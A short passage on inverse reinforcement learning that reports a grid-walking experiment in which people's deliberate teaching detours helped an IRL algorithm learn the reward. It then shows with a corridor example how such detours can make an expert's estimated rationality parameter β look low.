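In the second experiment, another 60 people crossed a grid where some colours of tile were safe and others cost points. Those doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing how to do it walked across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used plain white ones, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. A standard IRL algorithm learned the reward better from these demonstrations than from the efficient routes.

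But such detours can make a skilled teacher look careless. In the corridor, suppose the observer knows that the goal is cell 5 and that C = 1. The best-fitting β is infinite if the expert walks straight there from cell 3, but 0.63 if the expert steps right, left, right, right to draw attention to the goal. Paying a teacher more for a clear demonstration could lower the estimate further if the teacher responds with more elaborate detours.
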